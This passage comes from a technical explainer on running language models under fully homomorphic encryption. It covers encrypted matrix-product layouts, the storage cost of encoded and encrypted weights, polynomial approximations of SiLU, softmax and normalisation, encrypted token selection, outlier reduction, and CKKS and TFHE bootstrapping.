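| MOAI | None when multiplying by weights, and at least 1.7 times fewer than earlier systems across BERT-Base's matrix products | One per matrix product | Needs many prompts to fill the slots |
| Tricycle | Reduced by baby-step giant-step | One for a whole batch of products | Packs the attention heads together |
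| ELLMo | Fewer, with no extra ones for splitting and merging heads | Saves levels mainly in the nonlinear functions | Tested on BERT-Tiny, a much smaller model |

The level counts for THOR and MOAI come from a comparison in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how long each system would take on one layer of Llama-3-8B with 512 tokens. THOR would take 330 seconds to compute the attention scores and MOAI 693, but MOAI would be faster for the layer as a whole. Which layout is better depends on the shape of the matrices and on how many prompts arrive together.

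### Producing one token at a time

During decoding, the model processes one new token at a time, so its input is a list of 4,096 numbers, which fills an eighth of a ciphertext. Padding the rest with zeros wastes most of the computation on every token of the answer.

*Cachemir* fills the empty slots with shifted copies of the list, so that one multiplication handles eight diagonals instead of one. The four-by-four example works the same way with eight slots and two diagonals at a time. The list starts out spread over every other slot, as (1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0). Rotating it by one place and adding gives

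(1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 1),

which contains the list in the odd-numbered positions and a copy rotated by one place in between. The computer multiplies this by the top two diagonals, interleaved in the same way as (1, 2, 6, 7, 11, 12, 16, 13). It then rotates the list by four places, multiplies it by the other two diagonals, and adds the products, which gives

(10, 20, 44, 26, 42, 68, 92, 58).

Each neighbouring pair adds up to one of the answers, as in 10 + 20 = 30 and 44 + 26 = 70. A final rotation by one place and an addition put the four answers in every other slot, as the next product requires.

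The slots in between now contain meaningless numbers. Removing these numbers with a mask would normally use a level, but the model has to multiply the list by something else next anyway, for instance in a normalisation step. Yu and colleagues put the mask's zeros into that multiplication, so the two operations together use only one level.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this method takes 512 multiplications and 52 rotations, while an earlier method with zero padding takes 4,096 multiplications and 375 rotations. On a CPU, the time fell from 6.0 seconds to 0.6 seconds at level 1, and from 68 seconds to 4.3 seconds at level 13.

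The KV cache needs a layout that can grow. *Cachemir* stores the keys of eight tokens in each ciphertext, interleaved like the list above. The matrix product leaves gaps between the numbers of a new token's key, so the computer shifts the key to the next free position and adds it to the last ciphertext. To compute the attention scores, the computer fills the gaps between the query's numbers with copies of the query, then compares it with the keys of eight tokens at once.

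The values need a different arrangement because the model averages them across tokens. *Cachemir* spreads each token's values over many ciphertexts so that the weighted average comes out interleaved again. For Llama-3-8B, both the keys and the values of up to 1,024 tokens fit in 128 ciphertexts per layer. The whole cache takes about 17 GB, compared with about half a gigabyte in ordinary 16-bit form. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the layout isn't ideal for prefill, but found that this matters little once the model generates a long answer.

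Most of the gain comes from caching. Yu and colleagues estimate that, for one layer on a CPU, a simple cache reduces the time per token from 32,088 seconds with THOR to 823 seconds, and the new matrix layout reduces it further to 523 seconds.

### Multiplying whole matrices at once

MOAI's weighted sums suggest a simpler way to organise the work. If every ciphertext holds one column of the encrypted table M, the computer can collect the a-halves of all the ciphertexts into one matrix A and the b-halves into another matrix B. Decryption then reads

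S·A + B ≈ M,

where S is a matrix made from the secret key. Multiplying both sides by a plaintext weight matrix U gives

S·(A·U) + (B·U) ≈ M·U.

So A·U and B·U together are an encryption of the answer. The computer calculates them with two ordinary matrix products and needs neither rotations nor S.

Bae, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS*, develop this idea, which goes back to Liu and Zhang, so that encrypted products can run on the highly tuned software that scientists use for ordinary ones. If both matrices are encrypted, multiplying out

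(S·A + B)(A′·Sᵀ + B′)

leads to four ordinary products, A·A′, A·B′, B·A′ and B·B′, followed by some key switching. For large square matrices, the encrypted product took only 4 to 12 times as long as an unencrypted one in double precision. The difference used to be much greater. Bae and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 3.8 seconds on 12 cores for a small product that one core can do unencrypted in about 20 microseconds.

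A language model will not get the full benefit, though. A prompt of 128 tokens gives a table with only 128 rows, while the matrix A has as many rows as the polynomials have coefficients, at least 8,192 here. Unless many prompts share the ciphertexts, the computer would process 8,320 rows to get 128 useful ones, about 65 times the ordinary work. Preparing the weights in advance can remove the larger product, but only if they are available in plaintext. Comparing with double precision also understates the slowdown, because AI chips usually run language models in much faster 16-bit or smaller formats.

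Gentry and Lee (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic*, go further and build matrix multiplication into the encryption scheme. In CKKS, the slots are the values that a polynomial takes at certain fixed points. The GL scheme, named after the two authors, uses polynomials in two variables, so that each pair of points gives one entry of a matrix. To multiply two matrices, the computer writes one polynomial in X and Z and the other in Y and Z, multiplies them, and sums the result over all the fixed points for Z. This is the same sum that defines a matrix product,

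C_jk = Σ_l A_jl · B_kl,

with the second matrix transposed. The secret key does not involve Z, so it stays outside the sum and the computer can do all of this on ciphertexts. That again comes to four ordinary matrix products, plus one key switch and no rotations. A third variable allows a ciphertext to hold a batch of smaller matrices. The scheme also has its own bootstrapping, from Crockett, Gentry and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bootstrapping in Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic*.

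The disadvantage of GL is that it needs a lot of memory. In one of Gentry and Lee's tests, a single ciphertext held sixteen 128-by-128 matrices, or 262,144 numbers, eight times as many as a typical CKKS ciphertext. Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) report in *Terrazzo* that a direct implementation would need terabytes of graphics memory even for small language models, because the ciphertexts, encoded weights and evaluation keys are so large.

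*Terrazzo* avoids this in several ways. A GL ciphertext is a stack of smaller ciphertexts, and much of the work can be done on a few of these slices at a time. Bootstrapping produces its output in a compact form, so the nonlinear functions never have to keep full ciphertexts in memory. The weights stay at their ordinary size. These changes let BERT-Base run on a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. It averages about 7 seconds per input only when it processes 256 inputs together, which takes about half an hour.

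### Why unencrypted weights grow too

Even when the weights are not secret, the computer has to encode them as polynomials before it can multiply them by ciphertexts. Jayashankar and colleagues found that the encoded weights take 1.5 TB for BERT-Base and 112 TB for Llama-3-8B. That is about 14,000 bytes per weight in both models, compared with 2 bytes before encoding.

The encoded weights take up a lot of memory, partly because each coefficient has to match the ciphertext's large modulus and so takes many bytes. The layout also repeats each weight many times, because the same weight applies to every token and repeating it saves rotations.

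*Cerium* removes the repetition without losing any information. Suppose the slots repeat a short pattern whose length is a power of two, as in 3, 1, 3, 1. The encoding step resembles a Fourier transform, which describes a list as a mixture of frequencies. A repeating list contains only a few frequencies, so most of the polynomial's coefficients are zero. Before multiplying, the computer converts the polynomial into another form, which contains long runs of identical values. *Cerium* stores each value once and looks it up as needed during the multiplication.

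A pattern of length T leaves at most 2T different values, however many slots there are. In a layout with 128-by-128 blocks, the pattern repeats 128 times in each ciphertext. Jayashankar and colleagues measured reductions close to that factor, with BERT-Base's weights shrinking 96-fold, to 16.6 GB, and Llama-3-8B's 119-fold, to 982 GB. The Llama weights still take about 120 bytes each, mostly because of the large modulus.

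### The size of encrypted weights

Encrypted weights are larger for a different reason. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with N coefficients each, and every coefficient is a number modulo Q, which takes log₂ Q bits. The ciphertext therefore has 2N·log₂ Q bits in total. It holds N/2 weights, one per slot, so each weight takes

2N·log₂ Q / (N/2) = 4·log₂ Q bits,

or (log₂ Q)/2 bytes. The length of the polynomials cancels out, so only the modulus matters.

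| Form of the weights | Bytes per weight | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB |
| Encrypted, 100-bit modulus | 50 | 400 GB |
| Encrypted, 1,400-bit modulus | 700 | 5.6 TB |

A small modulus is enough if the model multiplies by its weights when few levels remain. In *Cachemir*'s settings, the ciphertext modulus is about 94 bits at level 1 and 586 bits at level 13, so each encrypted weight would take about 47 bytes at level 1 or 293 bytes at level 13. *Cachemir* already does most of its multiplications by weights between levels 1 and 4 to save time, and the same schedule would save memory if the weights were encrypted.

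Bae and colleagues also save space by writing the numbers directly into the coefficients instead of the slots, which fits N numbers into a ciphertext and halves the size per weight. The developer can generate the random half of each ciphertext from a short seed and store only the seed in its place, but the computer then has to regenerate that half for every use. Together, these methods would reduce storage from 50 bytes per weight to about 12.5.

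*Cerium*'s compression, however, does not work on encrypted weights. It relies on repeated values, but a ciphertext must look random to anyone without the key, because a visible pattern would leak information about the weights. Encrypting only the short pattern in a much shorter polynomial would be unsafe, because security depends on the polynomial's length. Encrypting *Cerium*'s repeated layout unchanged would take about twice the original 112 TB, since a ciphertext has two polynomials and an encoded plaintext has one.

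A system with encrypted weights therefore needs a layout that stores each weight only once. MOAI's column layout would be the worst choice. It multiplies a whole ciphertext by a single weight, so each encrypted weight would have to fill every slot of its own ciphertext. At a 100-bit modulus, the encrypted weights of an 8-billion-weight model would take 13 petabytes. *Cachemir*'s layout for decoding is much better suited, because its 512 plaintexts for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix have 16.8 million slots, exactly one for each weight.

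### The time encrypted weights take

Encrypting the weights increases computing time much less than it increases memory use. Gentry and Lee timed products of sixteen pairs of 128-by-128 matrices on one CPU core. The products took 4.2 seconds with one side in plaintext and 11.6 seconds with both sides encrypted. A faster library for the ordinary matrix products reduced these times to 2.1 and 7.2 seconds. The encrypted version took about three times as long, roughly as expected from four ordinary products instead of two, plus a key switch. Bae and colleagues' method has a similar ratio, though it rises to four if the plaintext weights can be prepared in advance.

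In CKKS with the diagonal method, each product of two ciphertexts normally needs its own key switch. But the computer can add the products while they still have three parts and then switch keys once for the sum, a technique that *Tricycle* calls lazy relinearization. The number of key switches then grows with the number of groups in the baby-step giant-step method instead of the number of diagonals. The method also needs shifted diagonals, and the developer can shift them before encrypting them.

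These ratios assume the weights are already in fast memory. If the computer has to load 25 or 350 times as much data for every token, loading could easily take longer than the arithmetic. Serving many prompts at once would help, because they could share each loaded weight.

Another option is to encrypt only part of a model. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) considers a user who adapts a model to private data under encryption, which makes the adapted weights encrypted as well. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each matrix, the product of two thin matrices. If these are eight numbers wide, the pair for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the ciphertext-ciphertext products are much smaller. A developer could likewise release a base model in plaintext and encrypt only its corrections,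 if it were willing to give the base model away.

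## Replacing the nonlinear functions with polynomials

Softmax, normalisation and the activation function work on encrypted numbers whether or not the weights are encrypted, so encrypting the weights hardly changes how much computation these functions require.

The operations in CKKS can compute only polynomials of an encrypted number x, such as 3x + 2 or x³ − 5x. No finite number of additions and multiplications gives an exponential, a reciprocal or a square root. The programmer therefore replaces each such function with a polynomial that approximates it over a chosen range of inputs.

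### Fitting a polynomial to a curve

Llama models use an activation function called SiLU, x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0 at 0, about 0.731 at 1 and almost exactly 16 at 16. Between −1 and 1, the best polynomial of degree 2 is about

0.2311x² + 0.5x + 0.0023.

At 0 the polynomial gives 0.0023 instead of 0, at 0.7 it gives 0.4655 instead of 0.4677, and at 1 it gives 0.7334 instead of 0.7311. Between −1 and 1 the error never exceeds 0.0023, and it reaches that size with alternating signs at −1, −0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.

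This pattern identifies a minimax polynomial, the one with the smallest possible worst error. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (Woo, Ryu and Kim, 2026) explains that the error of the best polynomial of degree d has equal peaks of alternating sign at d + 2 points (or more, as here). The Remez algorithm uses this property to find the polynomial. It picks d + 2 points, solves for the polynomial whose errors there are equal in size and alternate in sign, moves the points to where that polynomial's error peaks, and repeats.

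Chebyshev approximation is simpler and nearly as accurate. It writes the function as a weighted sum of standard polynomials, beginning with 1, x, 2x² − 1 and 4x³ − 3x, and drops the terms above the chosen degree. These polynomials stay between −1 and 1 when x does, and for a smooth function their coefficients shrink quickly, so dropping the later terms adds little error anywhere in that range.

### How the range determines the cost

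A quadratic fits much worse over a wider range. Between −16 and 16, the best one is about x²/32 + x/2 + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0, where SiLU is 0. A higher degree reduces the error, and the table shows the degree needed to keep it below 1/4,096, the precision Park and colleagues chose for Llama. They use the table's two middle ranges for SiLU.

| Range of inputs | Worst error of the best quadratic | Lowest degree for an error below 1/4,096 | Levels |
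|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.0023 | 4 | 3 |
| −16 to 16 | 1.0 | 44 | 6 |
| −24 to 24 | 1.5 | 64 | 7 |
| −100 to 100 | 6.25 | 266 | 9 |

The last column follows from the rule in *Fast and Accurate Homomorphic Softmax Evaluation* (Cho, Hanrot and colleagues, 2024) that a polynomial of degree d takes log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up. Each extra level therefore roughly doubles the maximum degree. The number of ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications grows faster than the number of levels, roughly with √d.

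The degree itself grows in proportion to the width of the range. Fan and colleagues cite a standard bound on the worst error,

error ≤ C · (h/d)ˢ,

where h is half the width of the range, s measures how smooth the function is, and C depends on the function. A range that is twice as wide therefore needs about twice the degree for the same error. Functions with a sharp corner are harder to fit. ReLU, an older activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, needs about twice the degree for every extra bit of precision.

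The increase from six levels to nine matters because the computer has to evaluate the polynomial in every slot. With 128 tokens, the activation function in each layer of Llama-3-8B acts on 1.8 million numbers, which fill 56 ciphertexts. If one of those numbers can reach 100, the programmer has to use the wide-range polynomial for every number in the same ciphertext.

### Activation functions

SiLU and GELU, a similar function used in BERT, are easier to fit because both satisfy A(x) − A(−x) = x, a property that *SPA* (2026) builds on. The odd part of each function is therefore exactly x/2, as in both quadratics above, and only the even part needs approximating. This does not lower the best possible error at a given degree, but the polynomial needs no odd powers above the first.

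An input outside the fitted range is a bigger problem than an imprecise fit. The quadratic fitted on −1 to 1 gives 67 for an input of 16, and higher-degree polynomials grow even faster. Woo and colleagues describe a degree-14 polynomial that follows ReLU closely between −1 and 1 but is off by about 4,090 at 1.5.

One safeguard is to clip the input first. Clipping can be approximated with polynomials that leave small numbers almost unchanged and flatten out for larger ones. Each additional polynomial applied in sequence widens the safe range by a constant factor but uses more levels. Woo and colleagues then choose the range that minimises the average squared error, weighted by how often each input occurs. Their method greatly reduced that error for GELU. For a language model, though, minimising the average error may be the wrong goal, because a few very large values can strongly affect the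 output.

### Softmax

Softmax takes the exponential of every attention score and divides by the total. Park and colleagues recorded scores as large as 39 in Llama-2-7B. The exponential of 39 is about 10¹⁷ and that of −39 is about 10⁻¹⁷. CKKS cannot represent both well because it keeps a fixed number of digits after the decimal point. An ordinary program avoids this problem by subtracting the largest score from every score, which does not change the softmax output. But finding the largest score takes comparisons, as *Efficient Softmax Reformulation for Homomorphic Encryption via Moment Generating Function* (2026) points out, and CKKS has no comparison operation.

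The exponential alone is manageable. The tutorial by Lim and colleagues gives the formula

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ),

which takes k squarings. With k = 7, it gives 0.3664 for e⁻¹, where the true value is 0.3679. The division is harder, because the total could lie anywhere in an enormous range.

To compute softmax, Cho and colleagues first subtract a fixed upper bound from the scores instead of the true maximum, so that all scores are negative or zero. They then divide the scores by a power of two, which makes the exponentials easy to compute. To undo the division, they square the exponentials repeatedly, rescaling them in each round.

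For the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example, subtracting 2 and halving gives 0, −0.5 and −1, whose exponentials are 1, 0.607 and 0.368. The squares of these exponentials add up to 1.503, so the computer divides each exponential by √1.503 = 1.226, which gives 0.816, 0.495 and 0.300. Squaring these gives the correct shares, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

For a wider range of scores, the computer divides by a larger power of two and runs more rounds. After the first round the numbers are shares that add up to 1, so for n tokens the sum of their squares lies between 1/n and 1, and a polynomial for the inverse square root only has to cover that range. Only the last round has to be accurate, because an error in an earlier divisor changes all the shares by the same factor and the next round removes it.

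For scores between −128 and 0 and a prompt of 128 tokens, this takes 18 levels for the scores themselves and 47 for the divisors. Each softmax has only one divisor per round, so the divisors need far fewer ciphertexts and take much less work to refresh. All the softmax calls in a 7-billion-weight Llama model with 128 tokens took about a minute and a half on one graphics processor.

Park and colleagues shortened the procedure by measuring which scores occur in Llama. They divide the scores by four and use two rounds, with a degree-15 polynomial for the exponential, so the scores go through 8 levels instead of 13, but the inverse square root then needs a polynomial of degree 128. To evaluate this polynomial, P, in slots that would otherwise be empty, they write it as P = U² + V² − m, where U and V have half the degree of P and m is a constant. The computer evaluates U and V side by side in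 the same ciphertext, and can split them again in the same way.

### Normalisation

Llama's normalisation step, called RMSNorm, divides each token's numbers by the square root of their mean square. The mean square takes one squaring and some additions, which leaves the inverse square root. Newton's method finds it by improving a guess. To compute 1/√a, the computer replaces the guess y with

y · (3 − a·y²) / 2.

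For a = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, this gives 0.472, then 0.4977, then 0.49998, approaching the correct answer of 0.5. Goldschmidt's method, which Yu and colleagues use for reciprocals and inverse square roots, rearranges the calculation so that more of the multiplications can run at the same time.

According to Park and colleagues, Newton's method takes less computation than a single high-degree polynomial but uses more levels, especially when the input a can vary widely. They keep the variation small by multiplying the inputs by a constant chosen for each layer, which puts them between about 0.18 and 5.5.

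### Comparing numbers and choosing the next token

A comparison asks whether a − b is positive, so it needs the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. No polynomial can jump, but repeating a simple one comes close. The polynomial (3x − x³)/2 pushes any number between −1 and 1, other than zero, towards the nearer end. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. These eight steps use about 16 levels, and a starting value closer to zero would take more. The maximum of two numbers then follows from

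max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + (a − b) · sign(a − b)/2.

If the keyholders are to decrypt only the chosen token's number, the computer has to find the highest score while the scores are still encrypted. Comparing the scores in pairs and keeping the higher of each pair takes 17 rounds for a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens.

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025) presents CutMax, a method that avoids comparisons altogether. CutMax subtracts the average from every score, divides by a multiple of the standard deviation, adds 1 and raises the result to a high power. For the scores 4, 2, 1 and 1, dividing by three standard deviations and taking the fifth power gives about 8.8, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The top score, originally twice the runner-up, is now almost nine times as large. After a few rounds and a final division by the total, the top token's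 entry is nearly 1 and the others are nearly 0. The computer can multiply this list by the model's table of token vectors to get the input for the next step, while the identity of the top token stays encrypted.

On one H100 graphics processor, CutMax took 3.4 seconds for a vocabulary of 32,768 and 4.6 seconds for one of 151,936, and it found the right token for all 100 test prompts in both cases. Avitan and colleagues compare these times with 163 seconds for an earlier system on four older processors and a vocabulary of 128,256. However, that system handled 32 inputs in that time, or about five seconds each, so CutMax mainly shortens the wait for a single answer.

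The server can also draw a token at random by adding suitable noise to the encrypted scores before running CutMax, which gives each token the right chance of winning. *Hyperion* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses running totals instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the running totals are 0.67, 0.91 and 1. The server draws a random number, say 0.8, and chooses the first token whose total exceeds it, which is the second. The comparisons can run in parallel, so the depth is that of one comparison. Sampling from 32,000 tokens took 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor, about a hundredth of the time earlier work took. Choosing a token is therefore a small part of the total computation.

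### Outliers and how to tame them

The degree of each polynomial depends on the range it must cover, which depends on the largest values in the model. Large language models produce a few internal values, called outliers, that are hundreds of times bigger than the rest. Park and colleagues found two kinds in Llama-2-7B and reduced both without retraining the model.

One kind of extreme value comes from attention sinks, which are tokens near the start of a text that attract a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. The extreme values appear when the model first processes such a token. Park and colleagues put a few of these tokens before every prompt and store their keys and values in the KV cache in advance. The added tokens are the same for every user, so they don't need to be encrypted when the weights are public. With this change, the largest inputs to the nonlinear functions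 fell as follows.

| Function | Largest input originally | With prepended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 39.2 | 32.8 |
| SiLU | 23.0 | 10.8 |
| RMSNorm | 2,244 | 7.7 |

Other outliers occur in particular features, which are large for many tokens. Rotating the model's internal space can shrink them. This is a different operation from the rotations that shift slots. One such rotation turns the list (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 9.7) into (4.95, −4.55, −4.85, 5.05), which nearly halves the largest number. With 4,096 features, a rotation can make a single spike 64 times smaller by spreading it across all of them.

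The rotation doesn't change the model's answers because the developer builds the opposite rotation into the weights. For a rotation R, a weight matrix U and an input vector x, (U·Rᵀ)(R·x) = U·x. The developer computes U·Rᵀ once, before the run, so most of the rotations add no encrypted operations.

The two remedies work best together. The largest output of the feed-forward network's final matrix was 311 originally, 12.1 with prepended tokens, 14.9 with rotation and 1.9 with both. Smaller values also help preserve precision during bootstrapping, which refreshes ciphertexts. Bootstrapping is designed for numbers between −1 and 1 and loses one bit of precision for every doubling beyond that. At a value of 2,244, it would lose 11 of the 12 bits that Park and colleagues aim for.

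Both remedies would also work with secret weights. The developer can rotate the weights before encrypting them, and can encrypt the stored keys and values of the prepended tokens.

### Keeping, retraining or looking up

The systems above keep the original functions and approximate them closely, and there is good evidence that this preserves accuracy. In Park and colleagues' simulations, errors of 1/4,096 did not hurt Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, while errors of 1/512 raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 6.13 to 6.33. Fan and colleagues started with the same precision for every function, then added artificial errors to find which functions could tolerate larger errors and therefore use lower-degree polynomials.

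Another approach is to replace the difficult functions with simpler ones and retrain the model. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* replaces softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which scores two tokens by the distance between them and needs no division by a total. Inference became 2.3 times faster. *PowerSoftmax* replaces the exponential with a power. Lim and colleagues report that Powerformer, a version of BERT-Base with simplified softmax and normalisation, takes 344 seconds per input, compared with 602 for THOR, which keeps the original functions. But Tricycle also keeps them and takes about 101 seconds, so better engineering has reduced inference time more than retraining has.

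Only the developer can retrain the model, and retraining a frontier model would be expensive. It would also produce a different model, whose abilities and safety the developer would have to test again. A beneficiary who was promised the same model that other customers use would have reason to object.

Another option is to evaluate the function during bootstrapping, which can apply it to every slot while refreshing the ciphertext, much like a table lookup. Xiao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Bootstrapping is All You Need* that this cut the time for an encrypted transformer from 662 to 350 seconds. The method needs no retraining, and the ciphertexts can be smaller because fewer levels have to fit between refreshes.

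Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *SoK* and counted 20 CKKS frameworks that run language models from start to finish, with up to 8 billion weights. They call an implementation model-preserving if it runs a standard model without retraining or architectural changes and encrypts the whole prompt. Only a fifth of the implementations qualified. Park and colleagues' largest run would not qualify, because it encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens.

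The survey also found that model-preserving approximations keep accuracy high on practical tasks, from BERT-Tiny up to Llama-3-8B. This contradicts earlier surveys, which had concluded that FHE could not feasibly handle the nonlinear functions of modern models. But Al Badawi and colleagues' own software so far runs only BERT-Tiny and the slightly larger BERT-Mini under encryption, so the Llama result presumably comes from testing the approximations without encryption. Nobody has published a comparable test for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Park and colleagues warn that larger models produce larger internal values, so the ranges would have to be measured again.

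### When a value leaves its range

Polynomials go to plus or minus infinity outside the range they were fitted to, as *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) illustrates. Newton's method for computing 1/√a can also diverge. A first guess of 0.4 converges for a up to about 18, but for a = 40, where the correct answer is 0.158, the next guesses are −0.68, 5.27 and −2,917.

The next matrix product mixes such a number into all the features of its token, and attention passes it on to later tokens. If the number outgrows the modulus, it also wraps around, as 59,898 turned into 898 in the toy example. The user then decrypts gibberish. An ordinary program could detect the problem and stop, but here the computer has only ciphertexts, so it keeps running. An input just beyond the range is harder to notice because the answer may still read well but differ from what the model would have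 produced.

Developers therefore run the model unencrypted on sample texts, record the largest values and add a safety margin. Fan and colleagues compared two collections of general English text and found that typical large values were about the same size in both, although some layers differed. They note that this doesn't guarantee every input will stay in range. A country that wants to use the model in another language, or on medical records, would need ranges measured on similar text. If the weights are secret, only the developer can take those measurements, so the country would have to give the developer representative samples.

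## Refreshing the ciphertexts and what it costs

These polynomials use up levels quickly. In one layer of a Llama model, softmax takes about 8 levels, SiLU about 6, and the matrix products another 6. Two normalisation steps and an extra multiplication in Llama's feed-forward network bring the total to at least 23, not counting the levels needed to compute divisors. A refreshed ciphertext usually has only 9 to 18 levels, so a model with 32 layers has to refresh its data dozens of times in a row.

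### The four steps of a CKKS bootstrap

A bootstrap starts by raising the modulus. In the toy example, the ciphertext (123, 586) decrypted to 1201, or 201 modulo 1,000. The computer now treats the same pair as a ciphertext modulo 1,000,000. Decryption would no longer reduce 1201 to 201, so the ciphertext stands for the message plus an unwanted 1,000. The pair (47, 63) would decrypt to 298 under either modulus. In general, the message m becomes m + q·I, where q is the old modulus and I is a small whole number that can't be computed without the secret key. In the typical case that *WHET* (2026) describes, the modulus goes from about 2⁵⁰ to about 2¹⁴⁰⁰. The rest of the bootstrap removes q·I.

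The second step moves the polynomial's coefficients into slots. The unwanted multiples are in the coefficients, but CKKS calculates on slots, which are the polynomial's values at certain fixed points. For a very short polynomial, one of these points is 0.707 + 0.707i. An extra 1,000 in the coefficient of X adds 707 to the real part of that slot, and 707 is not a multiple of 1,000. The computer multiplies the ciphertext by a fixed matrix so that each slot contains one coefficient. A polynomial has 65,536 coefficients but a ciphertext has only 32,768 slots, so a full ciphertext becomes two.

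The third step removes the multiples. The exact function would turn 201, 1201 and 2201 all into 201, but it jumps once in every period, and polynomials fit jumps badly. In 2018 Cheon, Han and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, presented the first bootstrapping for CKKS, which uses a sine instead:

m ≈ (q/2π) · sin(2π(m + q·I)/q).

The sine repeats every q, so I has no effect, and near zero it is almost a straight line. With q = 1,000, an input of 1020 gives 19.95, close to the correct 20. But 1201 gives 152 instead of 201, because the sine has curved away from the line. The message therefore has to be much smaller than the old modulus. If it is 256 times smaller, the sine is off by about one part in 10,000 at most.

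The polynomial for the sine has to cover many periods, which would normally require a very high degree. To avoid this, the computer finds the cosine of a fraction of the angle, then repeatedly doubles the angle with the formula cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, using one level each time. For example, starting from cos 0.25 = 0.9689, one doubling gives cos 0.5 = 0.8776, and another gives cos 1 = 0.5403.

The last step multiplies by the inverse matrix to put the cleaned coefficients back, which returns the message to its original slots. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a version that runs this step first, when the ciphertext has few levels left and is still small.

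### What a bootstrap uses up

*Efficient Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Sparse Keys* (Bossuat, Mouchet and colleagues, 2021) reports refreshing 32,768 slots in 23 seconds in one of its settings, on one thread of a desktop processor.

| Step | What the ciphertext contains afterwards | Levels used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the modulus | The message plus unwanted multiples of q | 0 | 0.06 s |
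| Coefficients to slots | The same numbers, one coefficient per slot | 4 | 6.5 s |
| Sine | Approximately the message, one coefficient per slot | 8 | 12.8 s |
| Slots to coefficients | Approximately the message, in its original slots | 3 | 3.7 s |

The sine uses 6 levels for a polynomial of degree 63 and 2 for doubling the angle. It normally has to run on two ciphertexts, but when Bossuat and colleagues filled only half the slots, one was enough and the sine took 6.3 seconds.

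Bootstrapping uses up most of the modulus it restores. In this setting, it raises the modulus to 1,241 bits, but its own 15 levels use 821 of them. The remaining 420 bits are enough for 9 levels of useful computation. A larger modulus would leave more bits, but security requirements limit its size.

The result agreed with the original message to 25.7 bits on average. Another setting gave 19.1 bits in 18 seconds and left 505 bits of modulus. Both precisions are well above the 12 bits that Park and colleagues aim for in Llama, so precision is a problem only for bootstraps that give up precision for speed.

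A bootstrap can also fail completely. This happens when I falls outside the range the sine polynomial covers, because the polynomial then gives a wildly wrong value. It happens occasionally because I is a sum of random terms, one for each non-zero coefficient of the secret key. With 192 non-zero coefficients and a range of −25 to 25, Bossuat and colleagues calculated a failure rate of about one in 49,000 bootstraps. Jayashankar and colleagues use 5,890 bootstraps to process one prompt with Llama-3-8B, so at that rate about one prompt in nine would have a failed bootstrap. To keep I smaller, their system switches to a temporary key with only 32 non-zero coefficients for bootstrapping.

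The two matrix steps account for most of the evaluation keys. A full matrix for 32,768 slots would take about 360 rotations even with the baby-step giant-step method. Engineers split it into three or four matrices with a few dozen diagonals each, as in the fast Fourier transform, which takes more levels but far fewer rotations. Each rotation distance still needs its own key, and the keys have to match the raised modulus. With four pairs of polynomials per key and a total modulus of 1,747 bits, as in one recent system, a key takes

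4 × 2 × 65,536 × 1,747 bits ≈ 115 MB,

so a hundred of them take 11 GB. Having more keys can save time. Bossuat and colleagues cut the computation by 20% with an arrangement that needs 1.6 times as many.

### How TFHE refreshes a single number

TFHE refreshes one small number at a time and applies a function to it in the same operation. The function is stored as a table of its outputs, such as 0, 1, 4, 9 for the squares of 0 to 3. To square an encrypted 2, the computer rotates the table by two places, giving 4, 9, 0, 1, and takes the first entry.

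The computer has to do this while the number 2 stays encrypted. A TFHE ciphertext hides its message behind a sum of known numbers, each multiplied by one secret bit of the key. For each bit, an evaluation key lets the computer rotate the table by the known number if the bit is 1 and leave it alone if the bit is 0, without revealing the bit. After several hundred steps, the table has rotated by the encrypted amount. The result is a fresh ciphertext. The function can have any shape, including jumps, which polynomials fit badly.

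Chillotti, Gama and colleagues (2017), in *Faster fully homomorphic encryption*, reported that each operation on single bits took less than 0.1 seconds. Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues (2026), in *High Throughput Meets Low Latency*, report that a current TFHE library running on an H100 graphics processor takes 0.8 milliseconds for one bit, 1.0 for a four-bit number and 9.9 for a six-bit number, about ten times as long as for four bits.

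Refreshing values one at a time is too slow for a language model. For a 128-token prompt, each layer of Llama-3-8B has 1.8 million inputs to its activation function, which would take half an hour at 1 millisecond each, even as four-bit values. Processing many at once is faster, but BOLT-FHE, the fastest such system that Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite, refreshes about 40,000 single bits a second on an RTX 4090, a consumer card, so it would need 46 seconds even at one bit per input. In CKKS the same inputs fill 56 ciphertexts, which an H100 can refresh in about a second and at much higher precision.

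### From minutes to milliseconds

The first CKKS bootstrapping took about a second per slot. Chen, Song and Chillotti reduced this to about 0.01 seconds in *Improved Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, mainly by splitting the large matrices. By 2026, bootstrapping took less than half a microsecond per slot on a graphics processor.

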